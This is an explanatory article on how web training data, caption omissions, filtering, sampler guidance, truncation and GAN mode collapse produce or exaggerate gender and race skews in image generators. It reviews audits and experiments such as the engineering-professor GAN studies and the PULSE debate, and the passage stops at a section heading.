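# How training-data composition shapes the stereotypes of generative image models

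## How an image generator comes to have a default person

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the picture tools inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers make such a model by training a neural network on a very large collection of images with accompanying text, most of it copied from the web. When a user asks for a person but gives few details, the results tend to show mostly men for one occupation, mostly women for another, and often light-skinned people throughout. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of this research, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe heavy skews as common even when the prompt is neutral.

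An image generator has a default person partly because a picture has to show more than a sentence mentions. The words "an engineer" leave open the engineer's sex, age, skin colour, clothes and workplace, and a realistic image has to fill in nearly all of them. A prompt that leaves open the attribute under study is underspecified, and whatever the model fills in is a default attribute. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) discusses many such gaps. For example, "a boss addressing workers" may well yield a masculine boss, because a model faced with a gap is "likely to revert to correlations in its training data". The gaps also extend beyond people's bodies, since an image of a man counting money in a car needs banknotes from some country and a steering wheel on the left or right. If a model links a group of people to a role,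 trait or setting that the prompt didn't ask for, the link is a stereotype.

### Learning from captioned pictures

Image generators are trained on images paired with text, called captions. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe how the makers of large public datasets collect these pairs. A program searches Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and picks out every image with "alt text", the line of text that a web page carries for readers who cannot see the image. Site owners often write that line for search engines instead, or leave it empty. According to figures that Hong and colleagues cite, 22.1 per cent of home-page images on the million most popular websites had no alt text, and 10.9 per cent of those with alt text had something useless, such as the word "blank".

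Even a careful caption may say little about what the image shows. Hutchinson and colleagues contrast a description of a portrait of Michelle Obama, which mentions that she sits facing the viewer, with a caption that gives her full name, birth year and birthplace. Web text includes both kinds. They also cite research finding that people describing pictures mention what they consider noteworthy or unexpected, so the details a caption omits are not random.

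Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. Training one goes roughly as follows. The developer's program takes a training picture x₀ with its caption y and mixes in random noise ε, at a strength that depends on a step number t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program measures the squared error of the estimate, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it, and goes on to the next picture. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, until a picture remains.

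This amounts to learning proportions because, when the noise is heavy, many different training pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest squared error is then an average over all of those pictures, weighted by how likely each is given the noise and the caption. The frequencies in the data therefore end up in the network's weights. A perfectly fitted model, run from many random starting points, would produce pictures in the same proportions as the training images with that caption, which means it samples from p(x | y), the distribution of pictures x given text y. The model has a spread of possible engineers rather than a single stored one, and each run draws one of them. This is why Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, regard the copying of a dataset's skews as the expected result of training and only their exaggeration as a puzzle.

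The older generative adversarial network, or GAN, pursues a similar aim by training two networks against each other. One makes pictures from random numbers, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Ideally, the generated pictures end up with the same distribution as the real ones. In practice, the first network often settles on a few kinds of picture that pass as real, a failure called mode collapse, and rarer kinds of people can disappear from its output. Newer designs change the method more than the aim. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on the "joint distribution of online images and text", which again means fitting the model to what the web contains.

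### What an omitted word does

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pictures of engineers, 250 of women and 750 of men. Caption writers are more likely to find a female engineer worth remarking on, so they mention the engineer's sex more often when she is a woman.

| | Caption names the sex | Caption says only "engineer" | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Men | 50 | 700 | 750 |
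| Share of women | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |

A user who types "an engineer" uses the words in the middle column. A model that fits these data perfectly will draw a woman one time in eight, although a quarter of the engineers in its training pictures are women, because most of those women are captioned with a different phrase. The same applies to clothes and settings. If hard hats are so common on engineers that no caption mentions them, the prompt "an engineer" will produce hard hats too.

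Real models are more complicated than the table suggests. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. It gives "engineer", "female engineer" and "technician" similar numbers, so pictures under one caption influence what the model draws for another. Developers usually take the encoder ready-made, and as Smith and colleagues note, it brings associations, such as one between "doctor" and men, from its own training on web data. The 12.5 per cent is therefore best read as showing only the direction in which the training data shifts the model's output.

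The example also shows that the phrase "training population", meaning the people shown in the training images that bear on a prompt, is ambiguous. It could refer to all 1,000 engineers or only the 800 with the bare caption. If 12.5 per cent of the engineers a model draws are women, the model appears to amplify bias (its output is further from an equal split than the training images are, in the same direction) when compared with all 1,000, but appears to reproduce the training proportions accurately when compared with the 800.

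### Where the proportions can shift

The mix of people can change at seven stages between the web and the finished picture: collecting images, filtering them, captioning them, training the model, sampling from it, tuning it later and rewriting the user's prompt.

The images developers collect determine the starting mix of people in the training data. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had crowd workers label 35,347 people in a sample of Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million web images. The workers labelled 63.6 per cent of the people as men, 35.1 per cent as women, and 62.5 per cent as White. Of the women, 42.8 per cent were posing and 5.1 per cent were doing sport, compared with 21 and 26.9 per cent of the men. A model trained on these images would be exposed to the link between men and sport before anyone had made a design choice about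 people. People may also be a small part of what developers collect. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a model trained with billions of pairs, puts the "People" category at about 13 per cent.

Filtering then discards most of the image-text pairs. A common tool is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. DataComp, an academic dataset project, used it to keep the best-scoring 30 per cent of 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues compared the pairs before and after filtering, and found that the filter dropped material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured material from Western countries. Some groups that were already scarce lost a larger share than plentiful ones. Programs inferred these groups from the text and images, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

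Newer pipelines filter more strictly. Microsoft's Mage Team, in *Mage-Flow* (2026), started with roughly 10 billion pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. Among other tests, images had to meet a minimum score from a program that rates beauty, which rose from 4.5 in the first training stage to 6.5 in the last. If such a program rates pictures of one group of people higher than pictures of another, each increase in the minimum changes the mix of people in the remaining images.

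The team also replaced the web captions with new ones from a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and writes text. It produced several captions for every image, from a short phrase to a full account of lighting and viewpoint. Recaptioning moves pictures between the columns of the table above. If the captioner always wrote "a woman" or "a man", the middle column would be empty, and a prompt that said only "engineer" would be unlike anything in training. The image model's output would then depend on how it generalises, which is hard to predict from the data alone.

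Images do not all count equally during training. The Mage Team trained on successively smaller and cleaner subsets and drew less often on common subjects so that rare ones would count for more, a practice called reweighting. In the invented dataset, showing the model each of the 100 images of women with minimal captions seven times as often would split the middle column evenly without adding any images.

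Researchers disagree about how much of the exaggeration comes from the trained network. Smith and colleagues attribute bias amplification to the network. Roos and colleagues held trained models fixed, changed only the settings of the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise), and found that this could either increase or reduce the skew. At least some of the skew that appears to come from the network therefore comes from the sampler settings.

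The best-studied setting is the guidance scale w, which controls how strictly the picture follows the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims at as

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w

where p(x) describes the pictures that the model makes with no prompt, and p(y | x) is how well the prompt fits a given picture. Suppose that with no prompt the model draws men and women equally often, and that "engineer" fits pictures of men seven times as well. At w = 1 the odds are 7 to 1, the 12.5 per cent of the table. At w = 2 they are 49 to 1, and women fall to 2 per cent. If the fit scores had the same distribution for both sexes, raising w would leave the ratio alone.

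Actual samplers only approximate this formula, but experiments still show the drift. Kim and colleagues generated pictures for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, a recent open model, the highest and lowest shares of women for an occupation differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. For the 25 occupations with US workforce figures, stronger guidance pushed FLUX.2 further towards the real-world majority in 96.2 per cent of the cases where that majority is male, but in only 39.6 per cent of those where it is female. They attribute this to the model's lean towards women when it has no prompt. Guidance steers away from the no-prompt picture, and so towards men. When they shifted the no-prompt input towards men, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear, which supports this as a partial explanation.

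After the main training, developers tune a model to make pictures that score well, often using a reward model, which is trained to predict which images people prefer. OpenAI describes this stage of its 4o generator only as "aggressive post-training". Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested which images several public reward models score highly. They began with images of people of various races, made from prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With the reward model HPS, 89.2 per cent of the images first labelled as non-White ended up labelled as White; with another, ImageReward, the figure was 76.1 per cent. Tuning on such a score therefore rewards whiter pictures, whether or not the developer intends it. But the experiment changed the noise and not the generator's weights, so it is direct evidence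 about the scores and only indirect evidence about models tuned on them.

Finally, a commercial service may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that this step adds cultural stereotypes of its own.

### Compared with whom?

To call a model's output skewed, an auditor must compare it with a reference population. Kim and colleagues define bias as Q − T, where Q is a group's share of the generated people and T is its share of the reference population, so the measured bias depends on which population the auditor chooses. Four reference populations are in common use.

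Comparing generated images with the training images tests whether the model changed the proportions it learned from. Comparing them with a workforce or a census tests whether they resemble the people of a particular country at a particular date. Comparing them with image-search results tests whether the generator shows users something different from what they would have found by searching. Comparing them with an equal split measures their distance from an ideal, which need not describe any existing set of people. That ideal depends on the auditor's categories, so an equal share is 25 per cent with four racial groups and about 14 per cent with seven.

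Women make up 12.5 per cent of the engineers the model draws, exactly their share in the barely captioned training pictures. That is 2.5 points below the 15 per cent in a country's engineering workforce, 7.5 points below the 20 per cent on a search page, and 37.5 points below an equal split.

Confusing amplification with repetition leads to wrong conclusions about causes. Roos and colleagues point out that a well-known 2023 audit of Stable Diffusion compared its output with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the model amplified the skew in its training data or merely repeated it. The distinction also affects the remedy, since amplification calls for better sampling or training and repetition calls for different data. The country whose statistics are used for comparison may matter as well. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit with English and German prompts, found no increase in bias relative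 to German labour statistics, whereas earlier work had found models more biased than US statistics. Some of that difference may come from the models tested, so the result is only suggestive.

None of the four comparisons establishes how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most audits with a stated ideal measure the distance to it but don't set an acceptable margin. One audit that did set a margin found that results for only 8 of 43 occupations were within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

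### The steps of an audit

In nearly every audit, the auditor chooses prompts that don't specify the attribute being studied, generates many images for each prompt, labels the people in them, and compares the proportions with a reference population. A single image shows almost nothing about those proportions, since a model that draws men and women equally often still draws a man half the time.

In the guidance study, Kim and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by an occupation, and made 100 images for each occupation with three random seeds. One program found the person in the image and another assigned a gender. The face fills the frame, which makes labelling easy but leaves out most of the clothing and surroundings, so an audit of surroundings needs a different prompt.

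Images can be labelled by people or by an attribute classifier, a program that assigns categories automatically. *BiasIG* (2026) uses a vision-language model with extra training on labelled faces. The program answers questions about sex, race and age in turn, tries again if the answer is "unknown", and discards the image if it keeps failing. The remaining answers are added up for each prompt. The procedure is sensible, but the totals leave out people who are hard to classify. Labelling error and sample size limit every audit of this kind, and methods vary so much that results are hard to compare. The *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), which covers 36 papers, found no common framework for evaluation.

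### Perceived gender and race

Auditors count perceived gender and perceived race, the labels that a viewer or a program assigns from appearance. A generated engineer has no gender or race of their own. The people in the training photographs do, but the auditor usually has only the photograph to go by.

Critics object that appearance is a poor guide to identity and that the available categories are crude. Garcia and colleagues accept both points, and measured how often viewers agree. Three workers labelled each person. All three agreed on gender for 92.5 per cent of the people, but on skin tone, chosen from six options, for only 27.1 per cent. Merging the six tones into lighter and darker raised agreement on skin tone to 80 per cent but lost detail. Even high agreement does not show that the labels are accurate. The workers could choose only man, woman or unsure, so a non-binary person could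 not be recorded as such, and *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* found that most work on gender leaves non-binary people out. The workers were also not representative of the world's population, since 73.8 per cent came from the United States and a large majority had lighter skin.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tried to tie their labels more closely to how people describe themselves. They took portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender, computed an average set of image features for each group, and assigned every generated face to the group with the nearest average. The match still depends only on how the generated face looks.

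Garcia and colleagues argue for labelling people anyway, because there is no other way to measure the imbalance. Labelling also makes sense for pictures in particular, because someone who sees a page of generated engineers knows only how they look, so any stereotype the page conveys has to come through appearance. Perceived labels are therefore a reasonable thing to count for generated people, though they remain guesses about the real people in the training photographs.

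## Generators trained on photographs of engineering professors

Two studies from the same group at Arizona State University directly tested what generators do with a skewed occupation by training them only on pictures of people in that occupation. *Imagining an Engineer* (Jain, Manikonda and colleagues, 2018) used one GAN and photographs of engineering researchers. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) worked on a larger scale, with several GANs and photographs of engineering professors.

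Because the generators that made these faces used no captions or prompts, every photograph in the collection affects every generated face, and the training population is everyone in the collection. The same photographs serve as the reference population, so any difference between them and the generated faces comes from the generator or the labelling.

### The photographs and the raters

For the 2020 study, the researchers downloaded faculty portraits from 47 universities on a US News list of the best engineering schools. They removed logos, blank records and administrative staff, cropped each picture to the face and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels. That left 17,245 faces. The cropping kept the generators from learning studio backgrounds instead of faces, but it also rules out any finding about clothes or offices.

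The main experiments used three generators. DCGAN is an early, widely used design that keeps the original GAN objective. ProGAN is a later design built to produce sharper and more varied pictures. CycleGAN alters an existing photograph instead of making a face from random numbers.

The researchers recruited 234 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label real and generated faces. Workers chose between "mostly masculine features", "mostly feminine features" and neither, and between mostly white skin, mostly non-white skin and "can't tell". The researchers labeled each face by majority vote. *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (Jain, 2020), the first author's master's thesis, adds that each worker in the DCGAN test saw 50 faces from a single source, plus photographs of Scarlett Johansson and Idris Elba to catch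 anyone clicking at random. The researchers discarded 18 of the first 132 workers based on this check.

The share of faces with mostly feminine features fell from 20 per cent among the real professors to 6.67 per cent among DCGAN's faces, averaged over three training runs. The share of non-white faces fell from 24 per cent to 1.33 per cent. The table also gives the figures from the 2018 study and from Microsoft's Face API, a commercial attribute classifier that the researchers used as a check on gender.

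| Labels from | Group | Real photographs | DCGAN | ProGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, 2018 | Feminine features | 16.67% | 5.08% | not tested |
| Workers, 2018 | Non-white | 30.91% | 13.56% | not tested |
| Workers, 2020 | Feminine features | 20% | 6.67% | no significant fall |
| Workers, 2020 | Non-white | 24% | 1.33% | 11.33% |
| Microsoft classifier | Female | 16.5% | 11.8% | 14.8% |

ProGAN roughly halved the share of non-white faces but did not significantly reduce the share of women. (In the classifier check, Jain and colleagues call the 1.7-point fall in the share of women significant, but their p-value is 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.) Both generators learned from the same photographs, so how far a generator exaggerates a skew in its training data depends on its design as well as on the data.

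### Why rare faces disappear first

Jain and colleagues blame mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of picture. A "mode" is a common cluster of similar images in the data, such as portraits of white men in their fifties. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a standard introduction to GANs, complete collapse onto one picture is rare, but partial collapse is common. A page of images from a partly collapsed GAN can still look varied, so the collapse is easy to miss.

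The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator D gives any picture a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that it is a real photograph. Training aims at

min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real photograph and E stands for an average. In other words, training adjusts D to score real photographs high and generated ones low, and adjusts G to raise the scores of its own pictures.

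In theory this corrects missing groups. For a fixed generator, the ideal score of a picture is p_data / (p_data + p_G), where p_data is how common such pictures are among the photographs and p_G is how common they are among the generated images. Suppose women are 20 per cent of the professors in the photographs but only 5 per cent of the generated faces, which are otherwise flawless. A woman's face then scores 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80, and a man's scores 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46. Generating more women's faces would raise the average score, so training pushes the generator to do so until every score is 0.5 and the proportions match.

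*Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains why practice differs from theory. The discriminator can recognize generated faces by their smears and odd textures, whatever the person's sex, so it scores nearly all real photographs close to 1 and nearly all generated ones close to 0. These scores carry almost no information about which group is underrepresented in the generated images.

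Training also corrects G only on pictures that G makes. For most starting numbers, the adjustments move the face towards the most common kind. They move it towards a rarer kind only if it is already close to that kind. G therefore receives few corrections on rare faces, remains bad at them and continues to make few. The objective does not directly penalise this gap, because G's part of the formula is an average over generated pictures, and a face that G never makes adds nothing to it. A diffusion model's training error, by contrast, covers every training picture, so a network that ignored women would do badly on each photograph of a woman.

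Jain suggests a further cause that applies only to skewed data. The discriminator D is trained on fewer real minority faces, so it is worse at detecting fake ones and scores them higher. In the most common version of the objective, the generator G's loss is −log D(G(z)), which gets flatter as the score rises, so minority faces produce weaker corrections. This argument seems incomplete to me, since a higher score for minority faces should also draw G towards making more of them.

 

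Jain tested the prediction that skew makes collapse worse, using computer-drawn scenes instead of faces. Each scene held two objects, each a red, blue or green cone, cylinder or sphere, which gives 81 combinations. Jain trained DCGAN three times on a set with all combinations equally common and three times on a set where some were almost nine times as common as others, then sorted 1,000 pictures from each run by hand. With the even set, the output differed only slightly from the training proportions. With the skewed set it differed much more, and the missing combinations were mostly the rare ones. In one run, 45 of the 81 never appeared, and a single combination made up more than a fifth of the pictures. Because the labels for these objects are hard to dispute, this is better evidence for the mechanism than the faces are, though it covers only one type of GAN.

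### Turning celebrities into professors

CycleGAN learns to convert pictures from one collection into pictures that could belong to another, such as horses into zebras. Its training penalises conversions that a second network cannot reverse, which should discourage needless changes. Jain and colleagues trained it on photographs of 16,500 professors and 16,500 celebrities, then used it to convert photographs of celebrities who were not in the training data.

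The converted celebrities looked much older, smiled and often wore glasses. Women's faces became more masculine and darker skin became lighter, while white men's faces changed comparatively little. DCGAN starts from random numbers, so its counts can show only that it draws some people less often, whereas CycleGAN started with a particular woman and removed features that were uncommon among the professors. The glasses and older faces also show that default attributes other than sex and race formed solely from their frequency in the portraits.

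The converter test is weaker evidence of amplification. If half of the celebrities were women and a fifth of the professors were, a converter that matched the professors' proportions would have to turn three out of every five women into men. Jain and colleagues did not count how often the changes occurred, and Jain acknowledges that the test does not distinguish exaggerating a skew from passing it on.

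The researchers also tested Snapchat's 2019 "My Twin" filter, which made a user's face look more male or more female. They applied the female version to 12 women and matched their cheek colour before and after to a cosmetics company's chart of skin shades. Of six women of colour, five came out one shade lighter and one did not change. Of six white women, two came out lighter, two darker and two the same. If the filter treated both groups alike, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight. Snapchat had not disclosed how the filter worked or what pictures it had learned from, so the result is anecdotal and can't be traced to any training population.

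### How firm the numbers are

The main percentages come from small samples. The workers' figures are based on 50 photographs of real professors and 150 faces generated by DCGAN, 50 from each of three runs. There were ten women and 12 non-white people among the real professors, and ten women and two non-white faces among the generated images. Given sampling error alone, the true share of women among the professors could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent. The 2018 percentages correspond to ten women among 60 real faces and three among 59 generated ones. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a fall in the share of women that appeared in both studies, but the samples are too small to measure its size precisely.

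The classifier check, which used 5,000 images from each source, also showed a drop in the share of women, but a much smaller one. The share fell from the training photographs to DCGAN's images by a little over a quarter according to the classifier's labels, compared with two-thirds according to the workers' labels.

Part of the difference may lie in how people judge unclear faces, since DCGAN's 64-pixel faces are blurry. When Jain and colleagues raised the number of votes needed for a label, the shares of real faces in each group hardly changed, but the shares of DCGAN faces labelled feminine or non-white dropped sharply. Either DCGAN draws these groups less convincingly, or raters default to "male" and "white" when they are unsure. The researchers doubt the second explanation because workers hardly ever chose "neither" or "can't tell". But raters who default to "male" would not choose those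 options either, so their rarity does not rule out the second explanation. AdaGAN, another design the group tried, produced the poorest images and the largest fall in the share of women, to 3.9 per cent by the classifier's count, which fits both explanations.

The figures for race are the most striking and the least reliable. No classifier was used to check them, and in 2018 the workers agreed much less about skin colour than about gender (0.326 against 0.765, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A yes-or-no label also divides a continuous range of skin tones in two. If DCGAN made every face slightly paler, many faces near the dividing line would change label, and the count would drop even though no group had disappeared.

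Diffusion models have since replaced these generators in most uses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, compared GANs and diffusion models on celebrity portraits, again without prompts. With a large diffusion model, attributes that divide faces fairly cleanly, such as "male", shifted by as little as 0.71 percentage points on average between the real and the generated faces. Attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "smiling", shifted by at least 3.25 points. BigGAN, a later GAN than DCGAN, shifted considerably more than the diffusion model although its pictures scored about as well for quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest mode collapse as a possible reason. Their measure ignores the direction of a shift, so it cannot show whether the rarer group's share shrank.

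*Studying Bias in GANs* varied the mix of Black and white faces in its training photographs in a controlled experiment, but neither Jain and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the mix of people in theirs.

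## Face generators trained on chosen mixtures of Black and white faces

On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a face-sharpening tool from Duke University, which produced a portrait of a white man. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that PULSE also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man. Researchers then argued in public about whether the training photographs had caused these results. In 2022 a group at Berkeley tested the question by training one type of generator on different mixtures of Black and white faces.

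### The argument over PULSE

PULSE cannot recover the detail that a blurred picture has lost. As Menon, Damian and colleagues explain in *PULSE* (2020), the program searches the faces that a ready-made generator can draw for one that would look like the input if shrunk to the same size. It looks for numbers z that satisfy

‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ ≤ ε

where I is the blurred picture, G(z) is the face that the generator draws from z, DS shrinks that face, and ε is a small tolerance. The search starts at a random z and takes 100 steps, each of which reduces the mismatch. At the largest scale, a picture of 16 by 16 pixels becomes one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each pixel of the input stands for 4,096 pixels of the output. Very different faces can fit so little information, and a search from a random start is likelier to end at a kind of face that the generator draws often.

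The generator was StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip company Nvidia, trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed this dataset. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote on 21 June, in an exchange that Andrey Kurenkov reproduces in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020). LeCun said that FFHQ consisted mainly of pictures of white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photographs taken in Senegal.

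Timnit Gebru, a researcher on algorithmic bias, replied the same day. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database. She said that many scholars had already explained this, asked LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities, and pointed him to her tutorial on the subject. Other researchers gave technical reasons. The computer scientist Charles Isbell noted that learning algorithms have biases of their own, apart from those in the data, and Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, wrote that systems can amplify a small bias in their data.

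LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause of bias, and listed others such as a model's architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it. But he argued that data is the main source of bias in current networks, because they learn from raw pixels rather than from features that engineers pick by hand, and that it was clearly responsible in the case of PULSE. He proposed showing the network each category of person equally often during training.

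Gebru's objection was about harms, which also depend on what people build and how they use it, so counting faces could not refute it. LeCun's claim about PULSE is narrower and easier to test. Menon and colleagues tried several explanations. Searching a wider or narrower range of z did not seem to help, nor did starting the search from many random points. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of Black people's photographs, 83.4 per cent of white people's and 90.2 per cent of Latino people's, but these differences were too small to explain what users had seen. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and Menon and colleagues cite a count in which 72.6 per cent of its faces were white and 10.1 per cent Black.

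According to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated Obama, started his own search from different random points, and obtained more non-white faces. This seems to contradict the Duke group's finding about random starts. The disagreement is hard to resolve because Klingemann showed results for one photograph and Menon and colleagues give no counts for their random-start test. Klingemann's pictures do show that StyleGAN could generate non-white faces that fitted the input.

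### Three mixtures and one generator

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained the same face generator on three sets of photographs with different proportions of Black and white people. Each set had 12,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces labelled by race, sex and age. Black people made up 80 per cent of one set, 50 per cent of another and 20 per cent of the third, and white people made up the rest. The generator, trained once on each set, was StyleGAN2-ADA, a successor of the one used in PULSE.

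Workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 1,000 faces from each generator as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. Three workers judged each face, and hidden test questions screened out careless workers. The researchers did the same for FFHQ and a generator trained on it. The table gives the share of faces labelled Black among those labelled Black or white.

| Training photographs | Black share in training | Black share generated, with 95% interval |
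|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 20/80 | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, 50/50 | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, 80/20 | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

The training share lies inside the interval in every case. The intervals allow for a true shift of up to five points, but they rule out anything like the collapse of minority faces among the professors. However, they cover only the sampling error from picking 1,000 faces. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

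The comparison also leaves out about a third of the FairFace generators' output, because workers could not determine the race of roughly 15 per cent of the faces and put another 18 per cent in neither group. If badly drawn Black faces were left undetermined more often than badly drawn white faces, the match would look better than it was. The counts that Maluleke and colleagues publish are evidence against this, because faces of undetermined race appear in their image comparisons at about the same rate, 14 to 16 per cent, for all three generators. If Black faces were harder to place, the generator trained on the mostly Black set should have produced more undetermined faces.

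LeCun's prediction about Senegal therefore holds for the mix of faces that this type of GAN draws. He was also right about FFHQ. In a random sample of 1,000 of its portraits, workers labelled 69 per cent of the people white, 4 per cent Black and 27 per cent neither. As a rough cross-check, *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) reports that about 10,000 random StyleGAN faces were 68 per cent white and 4.5 per cent Black. The white share is close to the one Menon and colleagues cite, but the Black share is less than half of theirs, so the measured share of a small group evidently depends on who does the labelling or on the generator's settings.

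### Truncation

One of those settings is truncation, which developers commonly use to make GAN pictures look better. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers z into a second list of numbers, w, which controls the picture. Truncation moves each w towards the average of all of them, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

At γ = 1 truncation changes nothing, and at γ = 0 the generator draws the same average face every time. At values in between, the faces vary less and have fewer flaws, because the generator was trained most on faces near the average. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of faces from the FFHQ generator and asked which was more likely to be fake. When a face made at γ = 0.5 was paired with an untruncated face, workers picked the untruncated one as more likely to be fake 58.7 per cent of the time.

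Truncation improved the FFHQ generator's pictures but reduced the share of Black faces from 4 per cent to 0 per cent at γ = 0.5, while the share of white faces rose.

A simplified model shows why a small group can vanish so quickly. Suppose a single number, normally distributed around zero, determines which of two groups a face appears to belong to, and the smaller group consists of faces whose number lies beyond some cut-off. Truncation multiplies every number by γ, which shrinks it toward zero, so only faces that started well beyond the cut-off stay in the smaller group.

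| Smaller group's share at γ = 1 | At γ = 0.75 | At γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 4.6% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Real faces differ in many ways at once and w need not follow a bell curve, so the exact figures mean little. But the model gives the same near-disappearance at 4 per cent, and it implies that the effect depends on which group is smaller, not on its race. Maluleke and colleagues classified 10,000 faces at each of eleven truncation levels, using a program that agreed with human labels 84 per cent of the time. They also found that truncation favoured the larger group, making the output whiter with the mostly white training sets and more heavily Black with the mostly Black set. Balanced data offers some protection, but not at full truncation, where even a generator trained on it produces only one face.

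This part of the experiment supports LeCun's critics, because the truncation level, chosen after training, removed a group from the output even though the training photographs stayed the same. The training data still determined which group disappeared, so a developer needs to know both the training mix and the truncation level to predict who will appear.

### Which faces look real

Maluleke and colleagues also tested whether a generator produces better images of a group when its training data includes more of that group. Workers made 54,000 comparisons between faces from the three FairFace generators, again choosing the face that looked more likely to be fake. The researchers used these comparisons to rank 3,000 faces with the Bradley-Terry model, which scores each face so that the difference between two scores predicts how often workers will choose one face over the other.

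The most convincing faces of each group came mostly from generators trained on at least as many faces of that group as of the other. The generator trained on 80 per cent Black faces produced 19 of the 25 most convincing Black faces and none of the 25 most convincing white ones. These are small numbers, and the pattern nearly disappears among the top 500 once the counts are adjusted for how many faces of each group a generator makes. Maluleke and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point. They say in their introduction that the quality of Black faces is constant whatever the training mix, but in their results section they say it rises with the share of Black people in the data.

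White faces ranked higher overall, making up 48.4 per cent of the top quarter of the ranking and 15.2 per cent of the bottom quarter, compared with 26.3 and 32.1 per cent for Black faces. To test whether the generators caused this gap, the researchers ran 1,700 comparisons between real photographs of Black and white people. Workers favoured the white person's photograph in 55.2 per cent of them (±2.3 points).

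In the published counts, workers shown one white and one Black face from the same generator preferred the white face 60.4 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of the training photographs showed Black people, 59.5 per cent at an even split and 54.7 per cent when 80 per cent did. The preference in the last case was about the same as for real photographs. The other two generators may have added to the preference, but a good part of it was already present with real photographs. FairFace may contain poorer photographs of Black people, because of lighting or cameras. The workers may also have judged faces of their own race more favourably, but this cannot be checked because the researchers did not record who the workers were.

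Some independent evidence suggests that a GAN can develop a bias toward light faces that its data does not explain. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran StyleGAN3's discriminator on the FFHQ photographs used to train it. Scores rose steadily with picture brightness, even though very bright pictures are uncommon in FFHQ. Raters labelled none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black, while Black people were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Pink hair, which is rare in the data, also scored well.

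These scores don't measure how often the generator draws light or dark faces. They could even mean that it drew too few light faces, since an ideal discriminator gives higher scores to faces the generator underrepresents. The StyleGAN2-ADA generators at Berkeley matched their training mix, even though StyleGAN2 has the same discriminator design as StyleGAN3.

### Why the professors came out differently

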